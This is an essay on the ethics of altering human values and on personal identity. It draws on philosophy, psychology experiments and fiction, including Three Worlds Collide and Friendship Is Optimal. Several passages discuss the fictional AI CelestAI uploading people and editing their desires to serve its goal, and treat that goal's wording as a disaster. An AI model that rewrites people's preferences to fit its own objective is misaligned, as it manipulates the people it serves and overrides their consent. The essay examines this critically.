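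People's confidence in their own values is also weak evidence for them. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, observes that any species that evolves intelligence will decide it likes the values it happens to have. The Babyeaters, for example, like theirs. Philosophers call this kind of challenge an *evolutionary debunking argument*. It casts doubt on our values because they come from evolution, which rewards whatever helps genes spread, whether or not it is good. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments mean for giving AI systems the right values. If human values are unreliable, copying them into a powerful machine would copy the errors too.

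However, doubts about human values don't support anyone else's values. The Superhappies' horror of pain is also a product of their history, and they like their values as much as humans like theirs.

Yudkowsky agrees that values should improve, but says that we need a standard to tell improvement from random drift, and that the only one we have is in our own heads. He thinks people always give up an old rule because of some higher one. Much of the campaign against slavery worked this way, with abolitionists appealing to beliefs that many slave owners already held, such as that cruelty is wrong and that all people have souls. Protecting the standards people use to revise their views therefore still allows nearly all of those views to change.

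That works only if the standards themselves are sound. If people were wrong about something so basic that none of their other beliefs conflicted with it, reflection would not expose the mistake. An outsider might see it, as the crew thinks it sees the Babyeaters' mistake, but the people who were wrong could not tell whether the outsider was wise or only persuasive.

Uncertainty of this kind favours choices that can be corrected later. If humans keep pain and discover a hundred years later that this was a mistake, they can still abolish it, though they will have suffered needlessly in the meantime. Humans who have lost both pain and any wish for it are unlikely to bring it back, so a mistake in giving it up may be permanent. The Lady 3rd would answer that a hundred years of needless pain is no small harm, because billions of children would suffer it before anybody discovered the mistake.

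### Lewis and the last generation to choose

In *The Abolition of Man*, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1943) worried that one generation could determine the values of everyone after it. Earlier generations had tried, but their methods were weak and their children resisted. Lewis was grateful that they failed, citing Plato's plan to raise infants in a state nursery and Locke's wish for children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry.

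Lewis imagines that science eventually makes education impossible to resist. The generation that achieves this has power over every later one, and within that generation a few hundred people, whom he calls the Conditioners, have power over billions. Later generations may own wonderful machines, but the Conditioners have already decided how they will use them.

Lewis thinks the Conditioners would differ from all previous teachers in more than power. A traditional teacher passed on a morality that he believed bound him too. Lewis calls this morality the *Tao* and thinks every culture has recognised roughly the same one. He compares such teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

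Lewis's central argument concerns the Conditioners' own motives. They have to decide whether future people will have a sense of duty, so they can't appeal to duty in making that decision. The same is true of goodness and of concern for posterity. Once they have set all these aside, they have only impulses left, and no reason to prefer one to another except that it feels stronger. The values of everyone who comes later will then depend on heredity, digestion and the weather. Lewis does not assume that the Conditioners are wicked, and he thinks that even kind ones would be kind only by chance.

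Hanna, who programs CelestAI, has even more power than Lewis feared, because she settles the future of several galaxies almost single-handedly. But her motive doesn't fit his account. She seems to act out of fear for humanity, which is an ordinary moral concern. The disaster comes from the wording of CelestAI's goal, and her concern for humanity doesn't prevent it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On the Abolition of Man*, takes Lewis's worry seriously, partly because AI might soon give some group of people this kind of influence. But he thinks Lewis fails to distinguish between several kinds of power. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. You can divert it to another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and will be glad to exist. Diverting the boulder decides what the next person will value, but this is different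 from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she sleeps.

Carlsmith also argues that Bob is not a slave. Given a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, Bob will predictably choose joy, but he chooses it for his own reasons and nobody threatens him. Everyone's character has causes, and having another person's decision among them does not by itself make someone less free. This argument is persuasive about freedom, but it leaves room for other complaints. Carlsmith counts it as tyranny for a dictator to fill the future with cheerful copies of himself, even though every copy would be glad to exist.

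Carlsmith also rejects the claim that the Conditioners would have no basis for choosing. If they ask whether to make people love cruelty instead of joy, they can answer no, because they love joy and don't want a cruel world. Lewis would object that they are using their love of joy to justify keeping it. Carlsmith replies that people who can change their values still have values while they decide, and have to use them. Jordan similarly argues that even picking the strongest impulse relies on the motives a person already has, so nobody chooses without any values. Jordan hopes that people who understood themselves thoroughly would draw on their whole character, and might use their new power to become more benevolent.

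These replies answer Lewis's puzzle about motives but leave much of his practical fear intact. Jordan admits that everything would depend on the state of mind of whoever made the first change. If that person were ignorant or in a hurry, the mistake would carry into every later decision. Carlsmith, too, thinks our civilisation is nowhere near wise enough to make such choices, and wants it to become much wiser before it tries.

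### Tests for acceptable change

Carlsmith doesn't have a complete theory of acceptable influence. He accepts something like the usual conditions for consent, but he also cares about the method. He is happy for others to try to change his morals with thought experiments, but not at all by adjusting his neurons.

Four tests come up repeatedly in arguments about changed values. Ordinary life already contains large changes to try them on.

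| Test | Religious conversion | Antidepressants | The Superhappy offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person assess the reasons? | Often, though some conversions come from a single overwhelming experience | Yes for the decision to take them, but the drug itself works without reasons | Akon can, but most humans never hear them |
| Does it happen in steps? | Sometimes over years, sometimes in a moment | Yes, over weeks and with an adjustable dose | No, it is a single package |
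| Can the person go back? | Yes, and many do | Usually, by reducing the dose slowly | Perhaps technically, but hardly anyone would want to |
| Does the earlier self approve? | Often only in part | Usually | Akon leans towards it, the pilot refuses, and nobody asks the rest |

#### Reasons

Augustine read and argued for years before he became a Christian, so he could weigh his reasons one at a time and reject any that seemed weak. Saul of Tarsus, according to the Book of Acts, was on his way to arrest Christians when a light from heaven threw him to the ground. He had only that one experience, and he could check it only with the mind it had just overwhelmed.

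An antidepressant changes people without giving them reasons, so the test can require only that they have good reasons to take it, which a patient can discuss with her doctor beforehand. But if that is enough, Akon passes too, because he understands the Superhappies' reasons and finds them hard to answer. The test is therefore an objection to imposing the change on people who never heard the case for it, but not to the change itself.

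#### Steps

People who change their values slowly can stop when they dislike where they are going, but they may not stop, because each change also alters what they dislike. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi can earn a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1% more willing to murder. One pill would hardly affect what he does, and he could give the money to the poor. Suppose every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous. The original takes five pills, planning to stop at 95% of his original pacifism. Once there, he is comfortable with 90% and takes five more. Eventually he is killing everyone he meets in the streets of Delhi, though he didn't object to any of the pills when he took them.

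Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. Even an arbitrary point works as long as he can't move it later. Gradual change is therefore safest when people compare each step with where they began. A patient and her doctor can do this by asking whether the drug is helping with the problem that first brought her in. A recruit to a strict sect may never make that comparison, because each new demand seems only slightly greater than the last.

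The Superhappies could also offer a fence, under which humans would give up bodily pain, keep embarrassment and heartbreak, and agree not to reconsider for a century. But Yudkowsky's worry about the path of courage applies here too, because people who grew up without bodily pain might want the fence gone, just as the 95% Gandhi sees no harm in a few more pills. The fence would hold only if the first generation could bind later ones, a small version of the power that Lewis feared.

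#### Going back

A changed person may not want her old mind back. Antidepressants show this in a mild form. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes a patient he calls Tess, who became confident and sociable on the drug. Some months after she stopped taking it, she told him that she was not herself, even though she had spent most of her life in the mood she was describing.

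Tess had at least experienced both conditions when she compared them, and for a time she judged the drug while off it. Converts who lose their faith can also look back on it from outside. A change that affects everyone at once and removes the wish to undo it leaves nobody in Tess's position. The Superhappies could correct this by leaving some willing humans unaltered and listening to them.

#### The earlier self

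Gandhi's argument gives weight to whether a person approves of a change to his values before it happens. This explains why people object to a pill discussed by the philosopher Richard Arneson, which would replace someone's attachments with others that brought him more well-being. A man who thinks his wife and friends are worth honouring for their own sake can refuse the pill even if he would be happier with different attachments. A strict utilitarian might have to say that others should in principle make him take it, which many people would consider a good reason to reject strict utilitarianism.

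However, the earlier self cannot always have a veto. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to shoot five children. Your only weapon is a dart with a drug that will permanently make him kind. He would never agree to it, but Carlsmith thinks you may fire, and most people would surely prefer this to killing him. You may not use the dart on a woman who stacks paperclips in her own garden and bothers nobody, however dull her values seem. The dart is justified in the first case because the Nazi threatens the children, not because his values differ from yours.

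The same distinction separates the two rewritings in *Three Worlds Collide* better than any general rule about protecting values. *Being Nicer than Clippy*, another Carlsmith essay in the same series, notes that Yudkowsky chose to have his aliens eat conscious children rather than waste their resources on paperclips. Changing an adult Babyeater who is about to eat a child is like using the dart on the Nazi, while changing a human adult who would rather risk heartbreak is like using it on the woman in her garden. Wanting to interfere in the second case is what Carlsmith calls a *meddling preference*, a wish about what other people do with what is properly theirs.

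A version of the Superhappy offer could even pass the tests. If the Superhappies explained the change to each adult, altered one thing at a time, let people return to their old minds to compare, and left alone everyone who refused, the offer would look more like medicine than conquest. Saul's conversion would have more trouble passing, since he would have fought it if he had seen it coming. Christians can reply that Saul, a little like the Nazi, was persecuting innocent people and that something had to stop him.

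Parents who had given up pain might choose to have children who never felt it. These children would have no earlier outlook to consult or override, so three of the four tests could not be applied to them, and the fourth would apply only to the parents' reasons. Like Bob, the children would probably be glad that their parents chose as they did. But the parents could not rely on that when choosing, for the same reason that the parents of Harman's deaf baby could not.

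## Who is left to benefit after the change

The novelist whose helper could make her love sunsets presumably expects to enjoy them herself. If the edit replaced her with somebody else, that person would benefit instead of her. Children who never felt pain don't face this problem, because they have no earlier selves to lose.

Uploading and editing raise this worry separately. An upload might have exactly the same character as the original person and still be only a copy of someone who died, while an edited person may keep the brain she was born with but want none of the things she used to want. Síofra, the heroine of Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens*, goes through both at once, so when she asks CelestAI whether she is still herself, she could be asking about the upload or the editing.

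The phrase "same person" adds to the confusion because "same" has two meanings. Two new cars of one model are exactly alike, which philosophers call *qualitative identity*, but they are still two cars. If the owner of one repaints it and dents the door, it is still the same car, which is *numerical identity*. A soldier who comes home from a war "a different person" has changed qualitatively, but he is numerically the same man, so he still owns his house and owes his brother money.

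### Three accounts of survival

On the *bodily account*, a person lasts as long as her body does or, in a common version, as long as enough of her brain stays alive. The philosopher Bernard Williams supported this view in *The Self and the Future* (1970) by imagining a threat. Someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will first replace your memories with someone else's. Most people would still dread the torture, which suggests that they expect to be the one who feels it, whatever happens to their minds beforehand.

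On the *psychological account*, the mind must last for the person to survive. John Locke explained this in terms of memory, and Thomas Reid objected in the eighteenth century with a story about a general. As a boy, the general was flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he still remembered the flogging when he captured an enemy flag. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is impossible.

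Parfit avoids this in *Reasons and Persons* by using chains. Two selves are *connected* to the extent that they share direct links such as memories, intentions and lasting desires. They are *strongly connected* if they share at least half as many links as nearly every actual person keeps from one day to the next. They are *continuous* if an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them. The general is continuous with the boy because his self on each day was strongly connected to his self on the next.

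Parfit himself thinks identity is not what matters. Suppose surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half in a new body, and both patients wake with his memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, most people who accept the psychological account would agree that he had survived too. But he cannot be both patients, because they are two people, and he has no more claim to be one than the other, so strictly speaking he no longer exists. Parfit thinks it would still be absurd for the man to dread this as he would dread death, since his relation to each patient is just what it would have been if the other had died. He has reason to care instead about connectedness and continuity, which he can have without identity. Connectedness comes in degrees, so on this view survival can be partial.

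### An upload that nobody edits

If CelestAI reads a man's brain perfectly, destroys it and runs his mind unchanged, he is dead on the bodily account. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins agrees that uploading would not preserve the person. As The New Atlantis reports, he thinks people who hope to move into a computer treat the mind as separate from the body, which contradicts their own materialism. *Downloading Hauskeller* (2013), a blog post about another philosopher's doubts, agrees that two minds with the same content need not be the same mind. Similarly, burning a diary destroys something even if a perfect copy remains.

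Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, takes the opposite view and calls brain preservation followed by uploading a cure for death. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues for this side by starting with small replacements. Nobody thinks a woman has died if she has an artificial eye, or an artificial hippocampus, the part of the brain that forms memories. If surgeons then replaced her neurons one at a time with devices that did the same work, either the resulting machine would still be her, or replacing a single neuron would have killed her. Parfit describes a similar series of cases, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Timeless Identity*. Surgeons replace half of a man's brain and body in the middle case and 99% near the end. In the last case, they destroy all of him and build a replica from new matter.

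These arguments make a sharp boundary hard to believe in, but they don't show that the person survives in the last case, just as some men are bald even though losing one hair never makes a man bald. Yudkowsky argues more directly that particles have no individual identities in physics, so having the same atoms cannot be what makes someone the same person. This is a good reason not to care about atoms, but a believer in the bodily account can reply that a brain replaces many of its atoms during an ordinary life, and that what counts is the brain staying alive throughout.

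On the psychological account, the man survives if a recording is an acceptable way to pass on a mind and CelestAI runs only one copy. The second condition is odd, because it makes his survival depend on whether a computer in another building runs the same file. Parfit's view avoids this, because it holds that the man has nearly everything he had reason to want from survival, whether or not we call the upload the same man. A reader of *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind*, an extract from a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider, was more cautious. He did not want to die, but thought the second-best outcome would be for an AI to simulate his memories and personality after his death. If Parfit is right, that outcome may be hardly worse than not dying.

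Someone who can't decide between these accounts might treat uploading as a gamble. Suppose a healthy woman expects to live another 50 years, an upload would last 1,000, and she values each year equally. She should accept if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the upload would be her. If CelestAI offers a million years, any chance above one in 20,000 is enough. It can therefore outweigh almost any doubt by adding years. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that a civilisation able to upload people could probably also keep their bodies alive for a very long time, so she would be risking far more than 50 years. But CelestAI has little reason to offer her a longer biological life, because uploading her as a pony serves its goal better.

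### One desire changed

If the helper leaves the novelist's brain in her head and only makes her love sunsets, she survives on the bodily account. She also survives on the psychological account, because she still has her memories, her friends, her languages and thousands of other desires. Parfit could add that a little of what matters has been lost, or perhaps more if she had planned her whole life around the novel.

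The edit therefore benefits her, if pleasure benefits anyone. But she is also the person who lost the novel, so the helper can't excuse itself by claiming that the woman who wanted to write it is gone and has no complaint. Lars is in the same position after CelestAI removes his dislike of being a pony.

Most people would probably agree about sunsets and ponies, but experiments suggest that they don't treat all mental changes alike. *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), by the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols, reports five experiments on which parts of a mind people think make someone who they are. In one, participants read about a man who had a brain transplant after an accident. Some read that he had lost the memories of his life, others that he had lost his conscience, and they rated whether he was still the same person. Other experiments asked about pills that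 each altered one trait, and about meeting an old friend after forty years. Moral traits mattered most throughout. Memories, especially emotional ones, mattered a fair amount, and changes to perception mattered about as little as changes to the body.

Strohminger and Nichols followed this in 2015 with a study of real changes. They questioned 248 relatives of people who had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or ALS. Frontotemporal dementia often makes people callous or reckless, while ALS mainly paralyses the body. The relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that they no longer knew the patient. Moral change best predicted that feeling, and memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers accounted for other changes.

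The philosopher Kevin Tobia (2015) showed that the direction of a change, as well as its size, affects whether people think someone is still the same person. His participants read about Phineas, a railway worker who survives an iron spike through the head. He changes from kind to cruel in one version and from cruel to kind in the other. Participants then rated whether they agreed more with someone who thought the man was still Phineas or someone who thought he was not. They were more inclined to think Phineas was gone if he had become cruel, although one change was the exact reverse of the other.

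Later work supports this asymmetry but complicates it. In five studies of how people think about changes in themselves, Molouki and Bartels (2017) found that getting worse seemed to disrupt the connection with one's present self more than improving did, though a decline was less disruptive for people who expected one. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to think a change reveals someone's "true self" when they approve of it, so liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes revealed it. The Superhappies would presumably say that removing a man's pain reveals his true self.

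A more serious problem is that participants may have been using "same person" the way people do when talking about the returning soldier. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022) revisited both the conscience experiment and Tobia's in two preregistered studies, testing whether people would keep using the same name and pronouns, as in "Phineas was kind, and now he is cruel". With this measure, they found no evidence that the kind of change or its direction affected judgements of identity.

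This fits how families behave. A woman may say that dementia has turned her husband into a stranger, but she still thinks he will feel the needle when a nurse takes his blood. The experiments are good evidence about what people love in one another and fear losing, but poor evidence about who benefits from an edit. They suggest that most people would mourn a Gandhi who took the murder pill much more than a novelist who gave up writing, although both would still be there.

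### A little every year

Small changes can add up until nothing of the original character remains. According to TV Tropes, Equestria keeps growing for hundreds of millions of years, and most of its residents never tire of it, partly because CelestAI can remove their boredom if they want. Lavender, the pony Síofra becomes, could live that long. Suppose she asks for one modest improvement a year, and each year she keeps 98% of the psychological links she still has to the woman who arrived. She would have about half of those links left after 35 years, less than 2% after 200, and about two in a billion after 1,000.

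On the psychological account, Síofra is the same person throughout, because each day is strongly connected to the next. Believers in the bodily account think she died at the upload centre, but they would say she survived if CelestAI had made the same edits to a living brain and kept it healthy. In that case, both accounts would make Lavender's distant successor numerically identical to Síofra, though the two have nothing in common. Parfit's view fits the case better, because he thinks connectedness is a large part of what people have reason to care about, and here it has gone even though continuity remains.

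The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge saw this difficulty in 1993. He thought that a mind that never grew would end up like a tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little sympathy for its original self. Perry (2004) hopes to avoid the second outcome by having immortals keep an organised, ever-expanding record of their memories, dispositions and past characteristics. He adds that everyone would need to develop at roughly the same rate, which Mistral and Crystal Seed fail to do. A record would help if Lavender still cared about what was in it. If she consulted it only as a historian might, it would preserve information about Síofra but very little of Síofra's character.

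*A short argument against immortality* (2013) concludes that trying to perpetuate one's present self is pointless because an immortal would change so much. One reader answered that the point is to experience the transition. This is a good reply up to a point, since Lavender has an excellent reason to want to live another year, and next year's Lavender will have an excellent reason to want the year after. But it gives Síofra a reason to want the early part of the transition and much less reason to care how it ends.

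Some people find such an ending frightening. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats identity as similarity to one's present self. Its author imagines turning into Mike, a middle-aged farmer in Iowa, and losing every trace of who he was. He would consider this almost as bad as death, even though Mike is happy. Similarity alone is a poor guide to identity, because it makes a like-minded stranger more "me" than I will be at ninety, yet people save for their own retirement rather than for such a stranger's. But the fear doesn't depend on this theory. If none of the author's memories, attachments or purposes survive in Mike, it is hard to see how he benefits from Mike's happiness.

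Not every loss of connection is sad. A woman of eighty may have almost nothing in common with the child she was at five, but few people think the child suffered a misfortune by growing up. The child had hardly any plans for the woman to betray, whereas adults often have such plans. Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as dead and of the man asking her to revoke the document as someone else.

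In middle age, the husband asks his wife to set aside her promise. He is numerically the same man, so she can't literally tell him that he has no right to speak for her husband. Yet she could reasonably feel that she made the promise to someone she can no longer consult, and that the man in front of her can't release her from it. Síofra could want a similar promise from CelestAI, perhaps never to edit away her love for a friend, even if some later Lavender politely asked it to.

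In *The Gentle Romance* (2025), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes gradual change attractive. A lonely programmer buys augmented reality glasses whose AI assistant predicts that he will one day live in virtual worlds and look back on his present self with love. He laughs at this. Later he uses an AI that forecasts, in his own voice, what he would think after longer reflection. When he starts recording only gentle messages for it, its forecasts become gentler, and he finds it easier to be gentle with himself.

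He marries Elena. A surgeon gives him an implant that can write memories into his brain, with safeguards that make him check every edit two or three times. By the time he and Elena let their bodies die, his brain is such a small part of his mind that he barely notices losing it. At a second wedding the two merge into one mind, which later joins a hivemind. When the hivemind separates so that each member can decide whether to leave for the stars, he is alone in his head for the first time in decades, and he thinks with love of the cynical young man he once was.

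This is Kurzweil's series of replacements with growth added. The new parts are already doing most of the thinking when the old brain stops, so nothing dramatic happens in the hospital scene to mark a death. The second wedding is harder to explain for anyone who thinks identity is what matters. If he and Elena were each identical to the merged mind, they would have been identical to each other, but they were not. Strictly, at least one of them ceased to exist that day, yet it is difficult to say what either of them lost. Parfit's view that identity is not what matters handles this case well.

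Ngo's hero also keeps far more than Lavender does after a thousand years. He still remembers his youth, loves Elena and feels drawn to the stars. The young man had reason to welcome this future mainly because it contains things he already wanted, and less because his successor feels affection for him. The merged mind's reasoning about the hivemind is less reassuring. It hesitates to join because part of it has always wanted to be exceptional, but on reflection it decides that it only ever wanted this in order to belong, which the hivemind offers. That might be real self-knowledge, but a mind that was slowly reinterpreting its desires to match what was on offer might reason the same way.

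### Companions designed for someone else

A designed companion has no earlier self to compare her with. The companion in Stephen's cell in *Failed Utopia #4-2* is a simple example, because she has no past at all. Butterscotch is an intermediate case. She remembers her first meetings with David, but CelestAI was playing her part then, and she got a mind of her own only after he uploaded. If there was nobody behind the character before that, she took no part in the early friendship she remembers.

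TV Tropes reports that the ponies CelestAI designs are perfectly happy and willing and that, according to Iceman, CelestAI values them as much as it values humans. They still exist only to satisfy somebody, who can treat them as lovers, friends or little more than bed warmers.

The argument that nobody has wronged them is that CelestAI could wrong a person by creating her only if it left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Butterscotch could not have had a freer life with wider interests, because a pony with a different character would have been a different pony, and Butterscotch would never have existed. She loves her life, so she has lost nothing. Parfit calls the difficulty of finding a victim in such cases the *non-identity problem*.

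The philosopher Gregory Kavka tested this reasoning in 1982 with an imaginary couple who had not planned to have children. A rich man offers them $50,000 to produce a child who will be his slave, and they accept because they want a yacht. The child's life is hard but still worth living, and he would not have existed without the deal. Almost everyone thinks the couple did something terrible. So it must be possible for creating someone to be wrong even if it doesn't leave him worse off.

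Unlike the slave, Butterscotch would choose her life if anyone asked. The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks this difference is decisive, and argues in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that it need not be wrong to make a person who enjoys doing other people's laundry. Like Carlsmith's Bob, such a person can act freely on desires that someone else chose for her. After all, evolution gave humans a desire for sex because that desire spread their ancestors' genes, and people who act on it are not slaves to their genes.

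Other philosophers reply that contentment can be part of the wrong. Thomas Hill's *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973) describes a wife who is happy to serve her husband, wears what he likes and hardly forms any interests of her own. Hill objects that she doesn't recognise that her wishes count as much as his. Schwitzgebel and Garza apply a similar thought to artificial minds in a 2020 essay, using Douglas Adams's fictional cow that wants diners to eat it. They think anyone who creates a being with human moral status should let it appreciate its own worth and give it room to develop values its makers might dislike.

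This objection counts against making someone who can't notice when her partner treats her badly, but not against making someone who will probably love a particular person. Suppose CelestAI designs one companion who is delighted by affection and hurt by neglect, and another who is equally delighted by both. The second will always be happier, but no one could tell from her happiness whether her partner was kind, and she could never recognise a reason to leave him.

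The companion in Stephen's cell may have the opposite problem. Stephen wants his wife back, so if the AI designed the companion to want only him, it made her happiness depend on a man who would rather be elsewhere. She is no worse off than if she had never existed, but Stephen now has to consider a real person he never asked for, and he can't do right by her just by wishing the AI had not made her.

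Parents also have children partly for their own purposes, such as help on a farm, but a farmer's daughter may dislike farming and move to the city. Butterscotch would be more like that daughter if CelestAI had made her able to tire of David and given her somewhere else to go. CelestAI edited David only after he had agreed to emigrate, but Butterscotch could not agree to her own design because CelestAI chose nearly everything about her before she existed.

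## What readers' discomfort is evidence of

Butterscotch loves her life, and so do most of the people CelestAI has changed, but readers feel uncomfortable. Philosophers often use such reactions as evidence, reasoning that if people recoil from a contented life, it probably lacks something valuable. But readers may also recoil out of disgust, suspicion or dislike of change.

### What readers said

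In Yudkowsky's *Normal Ending* (2009), subtitled "Last Tears", humanity accepts the Superhappies' terms. According to TV Tropes, he considers the other ending, in which the crew kills billions of people, the good one. Many readers preferred *Normal Ending*. An essay at All The Tropes attributes this to his design of the aliens, who live too well for readers to dismiss them as wireheads. Most people would rather be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied pig, but that choice is harder to defend when the alternative is a satisfied Archimedes.

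Other readers felt differently. In a discussion of the All The Tropes essay, one reader mentions someone who liked the True Ending best because it felt "like dropping back to the ground". Another suggests present-day readers may have more in common with the Superhappies than with the story's humans, who have legalised nonconsensual sex and let their children get hurt.

Which ending readers prefer is poor evidence of what they think about the change itself, because refusing it kills so many people. One reader would have refused the change if it were simply offered as a gift, but could not prefer the deaths of fifteen billion people to it. Suppose such a reader scores humanity's future at 10 without the change and 7 with it, and subtracts 5 for the deaths at Huygens. She would refuse the change if no one died as a result, by 10 to 7. But she prefers the Normal Ending to the True Ending by 7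 to 5, so anyone counting votes would count her as a supporter of the Superhappies.

Nobody seems to have surveyed readers of either story, so most of the evidence comes from comment threads, where people who disagree with an author may be more likely to comment. Suppose 1,000 people read *Three Worlds Collide* and 300 of them prefer the Normal Ending. If one in five of those 300 comments, but only one in twenty of the other 700, the thread will contain 60 comments for the Normal Ending and 35 against. It will look as if 63% of readers prefer that ending, when only 30% do. The first commenters were also readers of a blog about cognitive biases, and many were interested in using technology to improve human beings, so they were probably less attached to ordinary human nature than most people.

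Gwern's impression in *MLP* is that readers of *Friendship Is Optimal* split about evenly between seeing Equestria as heaven and seeing it as horror, but they may be comparing it with different things. One reader remarked that CelestAI would be a relatively good outcome, which makes sense for someone who expects most powerful AIs to kill everybody. Someone who compares Equestria with a pleasant life on Earth could call it a nightmare while agreeing with that reader about every fact.

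Some of readers' horror has little to do with changing what people want. One objection on TV Tropes is that uploading kills people and leaves copies who don't know they are copies. According to the same site, Iceman himself said that CelestAI could satisfy a serial killer by designing ponies to be perfect victims, some of whom would enjoy it. A reader could be appalled by both ideas and still see nothing wrong with helping Lars to like being a pony.

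### Why the offers might feel wrong

Readers of *Three Worlds Collide* explained the discomfort in several ways. In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part of the story, one reader argued that self-identity matters vastly more to people than overall utility, so the deal would destroy something of real value. Another reader thought the wish to keep one's identity is partly status quo bias, since a 25-year-old has already changed enormously since age five.

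A third possibility is that the discomfort reflects distrust of the aliens. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* told other readers that they were being very trusting of an advanced species that had already tried to manipulate humans with pornography. Others suspected that a single godlike being was controlling both alien species. Yudkowsky meant the Superhappies to be nice, but the only evidence Akon has of this is what they tell him.

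The details of a story may also contribute to readers' discomfort. Eating infants disgusts most people even if the infants have no awareness, though one reader was curious to taste meat grown in a vat from his own cells. Readers also mostly look at the changed life from outside, so they can easily picture the heartbreak that would vanish, but not an ordinary day among people who have never missed it.

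It matters which explanation is right, because if readers would recoil almost as often from a harmless rewriting as from one that destroyed something valuable, their recoil is very weak evidence of harm. A patient's approval of a brain operation is similarly weak evidence that it helped if the operation itself caused the approval.

Akon faces all these sources of discomfort together, so readers' discomfort with his story could come from any of them. To separate them, a researcher could write several versions of the story, each with one detail changed, and give each reader only one version.

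| Possible source of discomfort | Altered version | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The loss of something valuable | The Superhappies want to abolish hiccups and leave pain alone | Readers stop objecting |
| Dislike of change | Humans have never felt pain, and aliens offer to introduce it | Readers object about as much as before |
| Distrust of the helper | Human doctors offer the same treatment after a century of careful trials | Readers stop objecting |
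| Disgust at details | Nobody has to eat infants, and CelestAI's residents keep human bodies | Readers stop objecting |
| Looking from outside | The narrator grew up after the change and describes her own life | Readers stop objecting |

The results would need careful interpretation, because a single alteration can have more than one effect. Doctors are both more familiar than aliens and easier to trust. A narrator who grew up after the change might win readers over with her charm, even if something valuable was missing from her life.

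No one appears to have run this experiment with aliens or ponies, but philosophers have run a similar one with a thought experiment about another offer of happiness.

### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), Robert Nozick asks readers to imagine floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Neuropsychologists could use the electrodes to make them think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Readers would choose their experiences beforehand, and once inside they would believe that everything was real. Nozick asks whether they should plug in for life.

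Nozick retold the story in 1989, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes. This time the machines come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", which fairly describes how the Superhappies see themselves. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay behind to look after other people.

Philosophers have mostly used the machine against *hedonism about well-being*, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The argument runs as follows:

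1. If hedonism is true, people would be better off in the machine, because life there is more pleasant.
2. Most people would refuse to plug in, even when they consider only their own good.
3. The best explanation of their refusal is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.

The third step is the weak one. Most people also want money, but that doesn't make money valuable in itself. If some bias explains the refusals just as well, they are no longer much evidence against hedonism.

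Nozick's machine gives people a false world without changing their desires, whereas the Superhappies would change what people feel but leave them in the real world. Someone could therefore consistently refuse the machine and accept the Superhappies' deal. CelestAI's offer is somewhere between the two, since residents know where they are and have real company.

Nozick also imagined a *transformation machine*, which would turn its users into whatever sort of people they wanted to be. He was sure that nobody would use it to become admirable and then enter the experience machine. The transformation machine is closer to the sliders in Egan's *Reasons to Be Cheerful*, but researchers have done most of their experiments on the experience machine.

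### Students, strangers and a pill

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking students to imagine that they were already living in an experience machine and could leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% wanted to leave when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

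The Monaco result is the strangest. That life was both real and luxurious, so neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure explains why half the students turned it down. De Brigard attributes this to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for the way things are. But each group had only 24 students, so 54% was thirteen people and 50% was twelve. Leaving would also have meant giving up everyone they knew, which is a good reason to hesitate.

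People may be unable to report such a bias because, as the philosopher Dan Weijers warns in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, biases can skew people's judgments without their knowing it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he therefore varied the scenario, giving each student one of seven versions. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, only 16% would plug in. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that the scenario was supposed to rule out, such as the risk that the machine might break down.

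Weijers then removed possible distortions in stages. A version of the scenario with fewer of them raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what would be best for a stranger added 12 more. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine without knowing it, so neither choice was simply the familiar one. That added another 12 points, and 55% of the 82 students who read it chose the machine.

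De Brigard's results suggest a similar figure for status quo bias, the preference for one's present life. Among Weijers's students, who thought of themselves as living in reality, 84% chose reality, compared with 54% of De Brigard's students, who thought of themselves as living in the machine. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, it accounts for about 15 points each way. This estimate is very rough because the two groups answered different questions, but by this estimate status quo bias is one influence among several.

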